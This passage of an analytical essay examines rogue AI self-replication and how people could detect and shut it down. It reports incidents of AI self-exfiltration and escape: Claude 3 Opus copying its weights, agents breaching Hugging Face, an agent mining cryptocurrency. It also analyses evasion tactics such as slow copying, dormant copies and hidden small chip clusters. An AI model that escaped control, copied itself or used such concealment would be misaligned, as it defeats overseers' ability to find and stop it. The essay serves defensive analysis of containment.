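The early growth rate still helps estimate how fast defenders would have to respond. With a doubling time of 53 minutes, each copy makes another about every 76 minutes on average (53 divided by 0.69). Defenders who dealt with copies one at a time would have to shut each down within that period. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders needed ten days on average to remove each copy, they could contain only a replicator that took about a week or longer to double.

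### Would anyone notice the weights moving?

The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says that moving about 100 GB at each step would be noticed. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, points out that copying a large model is very different from copying a small worm. The Slammer worm, for example, was 376 bytes long.

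A connection of one gigabit per second carries an eighth of a gigabyte each second, so copying 100 GB takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table gives the time for models of several sizes, assuming the transfer uses the whole connection.

| What the copy sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 5 minutes |
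| 27 billion parameters at one byte each | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 36 minutes |
| O'Reilly's round figure | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| 5 trillion parameters at one byte each | 5,000 GB | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

On the slower connection, just sending Qwen3.5-122B would take about three times as long as an entire typical step in Palisade's chain. The largest models would take even longer to send. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters. A model of that size would also need a whole rack of chips at its destination. The objection is therefore strong for the most capable systems.

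Transfer size is less of an obstacle for smaller models. A 27 GB transfer is about the size of a video game, and Qwen3.6-27B did better in Palisade's tests than a much larger related model.

How easily a transfer can be detected also depends on the network. A hundred gigabytes leaving an accountant's office at night is easy to spot if somebody is watching the traffic, but the machines with suitable chips are mostly in places where people move models around all day. Air and colleagues also found that the agents used several transfer methods. In a few runs, an agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, without being told about that option. To a network administrator, this looks like a routine download. The library could block it, but only until the agent found the same file somewhere else.

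The shortage of suitable chips seems a bigger obstacle than the size of the model's file. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have the right chips, are reachable from the internet and are poorly defended. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have such chips. The chips are expensive, so their owners have a reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

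### Copies on ordinary machines

Two other experiments in 2026 tested ways around the shortage of chips. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm that runs a downloadable model only on captured computers with suitable chips. Those computers do the reasoning for copies of the worm on other machines. The worm doesn't rely on a commercial AI provider, so no provider can cut it off.

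*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the results of 15 seven-day trials in which researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, produced up to seven generations of copies, and exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Going from one machine to 20.4 in a week means it doubled every 1.6 days on average, although growth was probably faster at first and slowed as targets ran out.

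This is far slower than Palisade's simulation, but the experiment included many machines that could never have run the model. Even so, the network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it. The design also depends on the few machines with good chips. If defenders found those machines, the copies that relied on them would be unable to plan. Ordinary precautions such as installing updates, changing passwords and dividing a network into sections would also block the worm's routes.

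In October, Anthropic researchers investigated whether AI models could spread across household devices (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They split a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 television boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. The model worked, but very slowly, at 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study. At that speed, the 15 boxes together could produce roughly 25,000 words a day, including all the model's reasoning.

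In a separate test, a worm had to spread through eight cloud computers set up to resemble such devices. GLM-5.2, a large downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, installed a working model on all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the full sequence. Notes left by earlier copies raised later copies' success at the installation step from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent, so the copies could get better at spreading without any change to their weights.

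Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software started the AI programs, their instructions told the programs to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer is right that the study did not show a household device being taken over. GLM-5.2 also installed a much smaller model instead of copying itself, a limitation shared by Palisade's runs with Claude. To spread this way in practice, a model would have to be small enough to run on the devices and capable enough to install itself on others. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

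They estimate that such a replicator would double over days. If it doubled every three days and needed 15 devices per copy, it would grow from one copy to two million devices in 17 doublings, or roughly seven weeks. Two million devices is about the peak size of a botnet called Kimwolf. That leaves time for people to respond, but few people inspect their television boxes, and the Conficker worm lasted for years on computers whose owners noticed nothing.

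According to the Chinese account, those two million devices together have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Anyone could rent that much for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. A population can therefore be very hard to remove yet have little power to do harm through reasoning alone. Two million captured devices could still do plenty of damage in other ways, such as flooding websites with traffic.

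### Could rogue copies pay for their own chips?

An AI would not have to steal computers if it could rent or buy them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It assumes that the weights of a capable model have already leaked or been published. From there, four things must go right for the AIs:

- They earn money. METR's example is fraud in which criminals impersonate colleagues or suppliers by email to redirect payments. Capturing 5 per cent of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
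- They obtain chips. They could use shell companies to get past sellers' identity checks, or buy gaming chips from shops. METR estimated that gaming chips made up about 10 per cent of the computing power available for running AI models.
- They grow by spending their profits on more chips. METR found no decisive barrier to a population that could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people.
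- They survive attempts to shut them down, by spreading themselves over many small, hidden clusters of chips. After speaking to specialists, METR concluded that competent AIs could probably hide most of these clusters, which would make shutting them all down impractical.

At the time, models were weakest at getting money. The models in RepliBench could not pass an identity check, and fraud on this scale requires accounts that banks do not freeze. Models have improved since then. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba said an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

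METR's authors disagreed about how large a rogue population could become. At the rental prices in Palisade's paper, running Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s for a year costs between $44,000 and $70,000, so an annual income of $200 million would pay for about 2,900 to 4,600 such installations. With a smaller model on a single cheaper chip, at $1 to $2 an hour, it would pay for 11,000 to 23,000. Each installation can handle many tasks at once, so together they could do the work of many more people than there are installations. But a population of millions would require far more efficient models or a much larger income than email fraud is likely to provide.

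Growth through earnings would also be slow for software. Suppose each copy earns 1.4 times its rent and gets paid monthly. The population could then grow by a factor of 1.4 a month, doubling about every two months. If earnings fell below the rent, because banks became stricter or too many copies competed for the same victims, the population would shrink even if nobody found a single cluster. The ratio of income to rent plays the same role as the reproduction number of a virus.

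Another reply to METR is that few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could require chip sellers and cloud providers to check their customers more carefully. These checks wouldn't affect chips the rogue AIs already had, and gaming chips in particular are scattered across the world with no record of who owns them. But the checks would limit the AIs' growth, and their share of the world's computing power would fall as newer chips went to other people. If the world's total doubled every year and the rogue AIs gained no computing power, their share would drop to a tenth of its starting level in a little over three years.

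Restriction therefore works slowly and could fail if some countries did not take part. It seems more likely to keep a rogue population small than to eliminate it. Whether that is good enough depends on what a small population could do. A few thousand copies of a model that writes convincing scam emails would be a lasting nuisance. If the model could design a weapon or improve itself, the same number of copies would be far more dangerous, and limiting their chips might not limit the harm.

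A larger population of AI copies is also harder to hide, because it needs more money and electricity and has more dealings with people, any of whom might report it. METR's conclusion about hidden clusters is therefore more convincing for a modest population than for one that does the work of millions of people.

METR has since turned some of its attention to AIs that go rogue inside the companies that built them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A rogue AI inside one of these companies would already have access to excellent chips and would not need to earn money, but it would be running on machines that their owner could switch off.

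AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release. Over the same period, models' measured ability to copy themselves rose sharply. The companies may have good reasons, since replication alone does not make a model dangerous, but their policies now require fewer formal checks for replication.

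### Trading speed for concealment

Palisade's agents copied themselves as quickly as they could because their instructions gave them no reason to wait. Guan and colleagues chose not to optimise their worm for stealth. An AI that wanted to survive, and understood how people might find it, could choose to copy itself more slowly.

Copying slowly makes each transfer harder to notice. Sending 100 GB over 30 days requires only about 0.3 megabits per second, much less than a video stream. But at that rate, if each copy makes one other at a time, the number of copies takes at least a month to double.

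Suppose that making a copy quickly has a 1 per cent chance of alerting somebody and making one slowly has a 0.01 per cent chance. The fast population would typically be detected at around 100 copies, and the slow one at around 10,000. At Palisade's doubling time, the fast population would reach 100 copies in about six hours. The slow population, doubling monthly, would take 13 months to reach 10,000.

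Growing slowly also carries a risk of detection, because running copies leave traces. A copy uses electricity and chips, and the machine's owner may replace it or look into a high bill. Before reaching 10,000 copies, the slow population would accumulate about 430,000 days of running time (10,000 × 30 / 0.69). If each copy had a one in 100,000 chance of being noticed on any given day, people would on average have noticed the population about four times by then. The fast population would accumulate only about five days of running time before it reached 100 copies. Slow growth is therefore a good strategy only if running copies are almost undetectable. Defenders who search only for large transfers would miss a slow population, but those who also monitor chip use would have a much better chance of finding it.

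An AI could reduce this second risk by leaving most copies dormant. A stored file uses no chips and almost no power, and it would be very hard to recognise in a data centre full of similar files. However, dormant copies cannot earn money or spread.

Concealment would also make it hard for defenders to judge how far an AI had spread. If they found ten copies, those might be all that existed, or thousands of better-hidden copies might remain.

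There is little direct evidence on whether current models would behave this way. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent. In another study they cite, more than half the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a suitable computer cluster. Both situations were staged, and neither study tested whether a model could keep a spreading population hidden for months.

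Random inspection could detect a hidden population of AI copies without waiting for one to make a mistake. Suppose that 10,000 copies are running on ten million suitable machines, or one in a thousand. Inspecting 3,000 machines chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one copy, provided that inspectors could recognise it. Finding one would show that the population exists, but removing the population would require checking the other 9,997,000 machines. The sample would also have to include machines whose owners did not want an inspection, since an AI that knew where inspectors could go would have reason to run elsewhere.

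## Shutting down the machines an AI runs on

Finding a rogue AI doesn't stop it. Somebody also has to decide to act and then switch off the right machines.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a public library of AI models. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but the models directing them stayed on machines that OpenAI controlled, so this was not a case of self-replication. The incident matters here because its dates show how long the response took. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives the start and end dates of the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the June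 alert.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert reaches OpenAI staff, who decide not to stop the test |
| 9 July | The attack begins |
| 11 July | The agents breach Hugging Face |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
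| 19 July | OpenAI detects its agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says it was "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean it detected the attack on the day of the breach, a Saturday.

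Hugging Face removed the intruder without knowing whose it was. That protected its own servers but left the source running, and the agents spent the next six days breaking into OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI detected them eight days after the breach. A replicator that doubled every three days would grow about sixfold in those eight days, and about 160-fold in the 22 days after the June alert.

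OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident. Staff can also receive a warning and still let the activity continue, as they did in June. The 30-minute rule described earlier addresses that problem by making a pause the default for the most severe alerts. It might have stopped the tests in June if that alert had counted as severe enough.

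### Which machines are easy to find

OpenAI controlled the machines its agents ran on, so it could find them as soon as it knew it had a problem. A government looking for someone else's AI would have to start from physical traces.

Large data centres are hard to hide. At 0.7 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 alone draw 70 megawatts, about as much as 200,000 British households. The site needs a substation and high-voltage lines to supply that power, and rows of cooling units because nearly all of it turns into heat. Satellites can photograph this equipment, and the grid operator has to agree to the connection long before the first chip runs. Factories that make advanced chips are also hard to hide. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* notes that outsiders could use satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that such a factory had shut down.

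Small clusters are much easier to hide. Eight H100s draw less power than a typical home electric car charger, and 100 of them would not stand out in an office building or a small factory. An AI that spread 100,000 chips over 1,000 such sites would use as much electricity in total as the large data centre, but no single site would attract attention. METR had this arrangement in mind when it concluded that competent AIs could probably hide most of their clusters.

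When a rogue copy runs on rented machines, anyone can find the building, but the copy's account may be one among thousands. The company that runs the data centre can close that account quickly if it knows which one it is. Outsiders who don't know can only cut off the whole building, which also cuts off every other customer.

Most computing power for AI is probably in places that people can find. METR estimated in 2024 that gaming chips supply about 10 per cent of it. The other 90 per cent or so comes mostly from chips made for data centres, but some of these are in small server rooms, so large, visible sites hold less than 90 per cent of the total. Shutting down the large sites would still deprive a rogue AI of most of the hardware it could use, especially the machines with enough memory for the biggest models. Chip production is even more concentrated, in what *Technical Requirements* describes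 as dozens of highly advanced factories.

### Three last resorts

If people know which data centre an AI is running in, they can cut its power. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse case, in which the AI has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The paper examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global reach. It doesn't estimate what share of the AI each measure would eliminate, but its figures give some idea.

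The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, and the first and fastest part of the pulse induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which can destroy the small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up only 50 volts. Vermeer suspects that the construction of large computing facilities, the most likely targets, shields them especially well.

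The strongest part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area. The pulse from one explosion exceeds 75 per cent of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. At that rate, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500. The first pulse could come quickly, but nobody knows how long the atmosphere needs to recover before the next. It is also unknown what share of machines would fail even at full strength, and there is no practical way to find out without setting off a pulse.

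The pulse would do enormous harm to people. A slower part of it can wreck power grids, and other nuclear-armed countries would probably mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. An AI with backups or shielded robots might also recover before people did. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option and cutting power to a data centre or region would be better wherever people can identify specific targets.

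The second option is to shut down the internet, which would stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating but would not remove them. The paper describes three methods. In the first, the largest networks would simultaneously stop announcing which addresses they can reach, making most of the internet unreachable. The second targets the root servers at the top of the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. The third physically disconnects the cables and the exchange points where networks meet.

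| Method | Who would have to act | Time to take effect | How traffic could continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing routes | Nearly all the largest networks, most of them probably outside the United States | Short, once a government controls them | Smaller and private networks |
| Disabling root servers | 12 operators, nine of them American | About a day, as stored copies of addresses expire | Numerical addresses, which need no translation |
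| Physical disconnection | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Too long for a complete shutdown to be useful | Satellites, private cables and links within countries |

A newer security system for internet routes could create a choke point, because it relies on certificates anchored in five regional registries. But few networks use it. In a small 2022 survey of network operators that Vermeer cites, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested an early version.

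The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, by the Internet Society's count, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Traffic is concentrated in far fewer places. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic.

Such a partial shutdown would slow an AI's spread much more than its coordination. Suppose the remaining routes gave each copy one megabit per second. Sending the 119 GB of weights for Qwen3.5-122B would take 11 days, while a page of instructions would arrive in a fraction of a second. Copies already in place could therefore keep acting together, and small models could still spread within a country or a local network.

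A shutdown through the root servers would also be too slow to stop copies that reproduce in under an hour, as Palisade's did, though it might be fast enough to stop a population that took days to double. People would lose services that depend on the internet, including payments, traffic control and parts of the power and water systems. Vermeer judges that the first two methods might be feasible, at least temporarily, but a capable AI could probably get around them. People would then have to find the surviving copies without using the internet.

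The remaining option is to use specialised AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to the RAND researcher Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power to deny it to the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue copies. In principle, either could reach any connected machine that the rogue AI had reached through the same security flaws, but the rogue AI might repair those flaws once inside. Digital vermin would also not deprive a dormant copy of anything, because it would not be using any computing power.

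The police removed Emotet from infected machines in a similar way, but they already controlled the servers that sent the machines instructions, whereas a hunter would have to break into the machines. Its operators could give it whole data centres, which would be a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to find chips wherever it could. The hunter would also need enough independence to beat a capable opponent, and Vermeer doubts that people could grant that and still keep control. The vermin also replicate, so somebody would have to eradicate them afterwards. A built-in off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find it first.

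Vermeer considers these programs more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, though still highly speculative. They would also do less direct damage. Vermeer does not estimate how long they would take to build or deploy, but a government that started developing them only after the rogue AI had spread would delay its response by the whole development time.

Vermeer suggests using hunters first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse only if everything else fails. These measures could interfere with each other. Shutting down the internet would confine the hunters to the machines they had already reached, and a pulse would destroy the data centres that gave them their advantage.

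### A simulated crisis

These options assume that the government knows it is fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise in which the government does not know this at first. The paper reports that 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played members of the National Security Council advising the president.

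In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide. The organisers chose the one-week gap and did not measure how long participants spent trying to identify the attacker. The gap is plausible, though, since in July 2026 nine days passed between the breach of Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were behind it.

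The question of who was responsible dominated the first half because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had attacked, participants wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

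Participants did find some steps that made sense regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A government could take those steps during the week it spent on attribution. In the growth model used here, doing so shortens the response delay, D, even though the investigation takes just as long.

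Smith and colleagues report that participants struggled to choose what to switch off. Participants wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but had no detailed one, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors instead. They thought the government had little ability to shut down robots and other connected machines, many of which were made by foreign companies. Some wanted shutdown switches physically built into these products, because an AI that controlled a machine's software could ignore a command to stop. Two groups discussed the security and civil-rights problems that such switches would create.

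In the second half of the exercise, participants proposed counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, partly because the scenario had already spread the AI so widely. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack in a crisis than of what would work. For example, one group noted that it could not rely on ordinary telephones and email to organise a shutdown, because the AI would probably have compromised them.

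### Measures to prepare in advance

A register of AI chips would supply part of the missing list. Manufacturers and distributors would report where each chip went, and inspectors would check data centres against the records. *Technical Requirements* finds no technological obstacle to either step. A more ambitious version, in which chips securely report their own location, still has no working prototypes or settled design.

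Like the customer checks discussed earlier, a register would miss existing chips, which their owners could resell or smuggle. But those chips would make up a smaller share of total computing power as new ones were added. *Technical Requirements* cites a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, a register that missed every existing chip would still cover 90 per cent of computing power two years after it began. More efficient models would let an AI do more with the remaining 10 per cent.

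A register also records where a chip is but not what it is running, so it would not reveal a rogue copy on a rented machine. It requires intrusive oversight as well. *Technical Requirements* acknowledges that its measures would greatly expand international authority over AI development, but argues that governments would need far more invasive controls if they waited until dangerous AI had spread.

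Chips that need authorisation to run would deal with hidden clusters more directly than any other measure discussed here. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should have an "operating license" and stop working without it. Unlike an ordinary off switch, which has to reach every machine, a licence expires by itself. If chips had to renew their licences every 30 days, a hidden machine that could not renew would stop after 15 days on average, even if nobody found it.

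Refusing to renew chip licences would stop a runaway AI only if the authorities knew which licences to refuse. Requiring owners to identify themselves would cut off stolen or secretly bought chips, but the authorities would still renew the licences of an honest company whose chips were running a copy unnoticed. Shorter licences would stop a rogue AI sooner but also make accidental shutdowns more likely. With one-day licences, a fault that stopped renewals for a day could shut down every chip that depended on the system.

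Governments may also refuse to buy chips that another country can disable, and some would have a reason to make their own without the feature. The think tank accepts that countries would have to coordinate to include it in all cutting-edge chips. A criminal or an AI that stole the signing keys could authorise its own chips or switch off other people's. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated tampering. *Technical Requirements* puts control through hardware features in its lowest readiness category.

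Companies already sell simpler controls. Axios describes Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which can stop anything from a single request to a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. Blocking credentials suits agents that work inside a company's own systems, but it would do little against an AI running its own weights on a stolen computer, or one that made its own credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

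Shutdown procedures agreed in advance need no new hardware. After the incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without a human decision. Governments could make similar agreements with data-centre operators and with each other. According to Vermeer, such planning would make quick local and national responses possible, instead of desperate global measures by one country.

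The main objection to automatic shutdown is that the alarms are unreliable. In an Anthropic test that Axios reports, monitors missed 20 of 40 staged attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. False alarms would also cause disruption. If one alarm in 100 were real and each alarm triggered a day-long shutdown, there would be 100 days of disruption for every real threat stopped. That may be acceptable for a company's internal tests but not for a national power grid. Shutdown procedures between rival countries would be difficult for another reason, because each country would have to trust that the other was reporting a genuine emergency and would shut down its own machines too.

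### The cost of cutting shared infrastructure

Cutting off an AI's electricity, networks or data centres also cuts off the people who share them, so a shutdown does more harm the more widely the AI has spread. Closing one rented account affects one customer. Cutting power to a data centre may also take down the systems of shops, hospitals and government offices that rent machines there. Cutting off a region or the whole internet harms millions of people who have nothing to do with the AI. Network staff could block the port Slammer used to spread because few important services needed it, but an AI could deliberately place its copies on machines that people cannot do without.

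The AI could also outlast a shutdown more easily than people could. A copy on a disk loses nothing while the power is off, but a hospital's generators may run out of fuel within days. Officials would know this and have good reason to wait for more certainty before acting. The delay would let the AI spread further, which would make the eventual shutdown even more disruptive.

Preparation can make a shutdown less disruptive. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a better understanding of how emergency measures would affect society. Keeping AI chips in separate buildings from the computers that run essential services would let the authorities cut power to the chips alone. Officials can also order a shutdown sooner if it will cause less disruption. Separating the chips would help less as hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely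 on AI for their ordinary work, because shutting down the chips would then interrupt that work too.

People can use shared infrastructure to control an AI only while the AI depends on it as much as they do. Vermeer's worst case includes an AI that can keep its machines running without human maintenance. If that AI also generated its own power, shutting down the grid would mainly hurt the people trying to stop it.

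## Robot factories: how fast they could double and how visible they would be

An AI could stop depending on human infrastructure only by building its own, which would require robots, mines, factories and power stations. These are far bulkier than a file of model weights and far slower to copy. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years, and making robots still requires a lot of human work.

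If robots did all of that work, each new batch would enlarge the workforce that built the next, so the robot population could grow exponentially. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a network of factories that replicates as a whole, so no single robot would need to copy itself. One plant might make motors, another the machines that wind motors, and a third the steel for both. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production this way would raise economic growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research.

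### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Forethought expects output to rise before robots are good enough to replace manual workers, because AI could direct those workers better than human managers do. An AI might watch and listen through phones that workers wear, and advise them in real time. Forethought estimates that this could roughly double each worker's output, that better-run firms could triple it again, and that people who had lost office jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds down to about ten. A version of *The Industrial Explosion* on an online forum suggests the increase could happen within a few years.

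The tenfold estimate is probably too high. The first two gains overlap, since a well-run firm owes part of its lead to productive workers, and the multiplication leaves out the extra machines and materials needed to produce ten times the output. The gain also happens only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work. An AI at this stage would still be fairly easy to stop, since the people it relies on could stop working.

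Robots that replaced those workers would remove both limits. Forethought makes two estimates of how fast such robots could double, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it. The first compares the roughly $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturers produced in 2022 with the $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment they used. If all that output had consisted of new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

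The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is realistic only if the factories to build it already exist. A fast-growing robot population would need new factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

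Both methods are crude, and Forethought calls the note rough. The note's main text gives an initial doubling time "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends with "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but a much larger economy supplied their factories. They are therefore a better guide to the start of a robot boom than to robots that have to build everything themselves.

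Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects, based on the experience of other industries, that the robot population will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, nine doublings (a 512-fold increase) would take five and a quarter years instead of nine.

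### Binder's calculation

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the researcher Damon Binder replaced these rough ratios with government data on 398 American industries. Binder started from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other to produce a dollar of output. Aluminium smelters, for instance, buy ore and electricity. Binder then added the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and the rate at which they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and buildings lose 2 to 4 per cent. Finally, Binder replaced the workers in the calculation with robots and data centres.

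From these figures Binder calculated the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. In the notation of input-output analysis, the economy has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists every industry's annual output. Of that output, the industries use up Ax in production, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. The rest, gBx, goes to expansion, where g is the growth rate and B is the equipment and buildings needed per unit of annual output. The von Neumann rate is the largest g that some mix of industries can sustain.

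An economy with only two industries, machines and steel, shows how this works. All the numbers are invented:

- Making 100 machines a year takes 40 tonnes of steel.
- The machine factories need 75 machines to make that many, and the steelworks need 50 to make the steel, so 125 machines are in use.
- A tenth of the machines, or 12.5, wear out each year.

Of the 100 new machines, 87.5 are left for expansion. The economy therefore grows at 87.5/125, or 0.70 a year, and doubles in about one year (0.69 divided by 0.70).

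The growth rate of 0.70 a year depends on having the right mix of industries. If the steelworks had 75 of the 125 machines and the factories had 50, the factories could make 67 machines a year, and the growth rate would start at 0.43. A six-month delay in installing each new machine would also lower the growth rate, from 0.70 to about 0.52, because the machines entering service at any time would have been made by the smaller economy of six months earlier.

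For the real American data, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central growth rate of 0.788 a year, or one doubling every 10.6 months. This assumes that factories run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and that a robot body costs $30,000. The table adds complications one at a time. Its right-hand column assumes a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs every hour of the week.

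| Assumption, added to those above it | Growth per year and doubling time, with normal stops | With no stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and data centres replace workers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| New equipment waits one month and new buildings six | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
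| People consume part of the output | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Consumption slows growth most, but a runaway AI would have little reason to divert output to consumption. Robot prices matter less, because even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double every 18 months, before accounting for further complications.

Depletion of metal ores would barely slow growth. As miners turned to poorer deposits, copper and nickel mines might need two to three times as much equipment, and iron mines about one and a half times as much, but this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. Oil is a harder limit, because building enough capital for an economy four times the size would use up most of the remaining reserves. With nuclear power at the prices expected for 2030, the growth rate would be 0.50, and with solar panels and batteries 0.45, which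 means doubling every 17 to 18 months. The solar figure is too high because it includes only four hours of storage.

Long construction times would not prevent fast growth. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. Even if new buildings stood idle for two years on average, the economy would double in about a year and a half.

No economy could start at these speeds, because none has the right mix of industries. For the fastest growth, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of American output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again. Robot production would meanwhile grow from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

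In the longer run, Binder expects growth to be considerably faster than the central result, once production methods are no longer suited to human workers and wages. Robot factories need no offices. They could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, or return to older methods that need more labour but less equipment. A later calculation in the same series includes such changes and gives a doubling time of four to eight months.

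### Objections to the yearly figure

Input-output tables have predicted real economies well. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used them to project American steel requirements for 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting five years ahead for an economy that ran on human labour. Binder uses the same method for an economy in which nobody works and machinery's share of output is 16 times as large.

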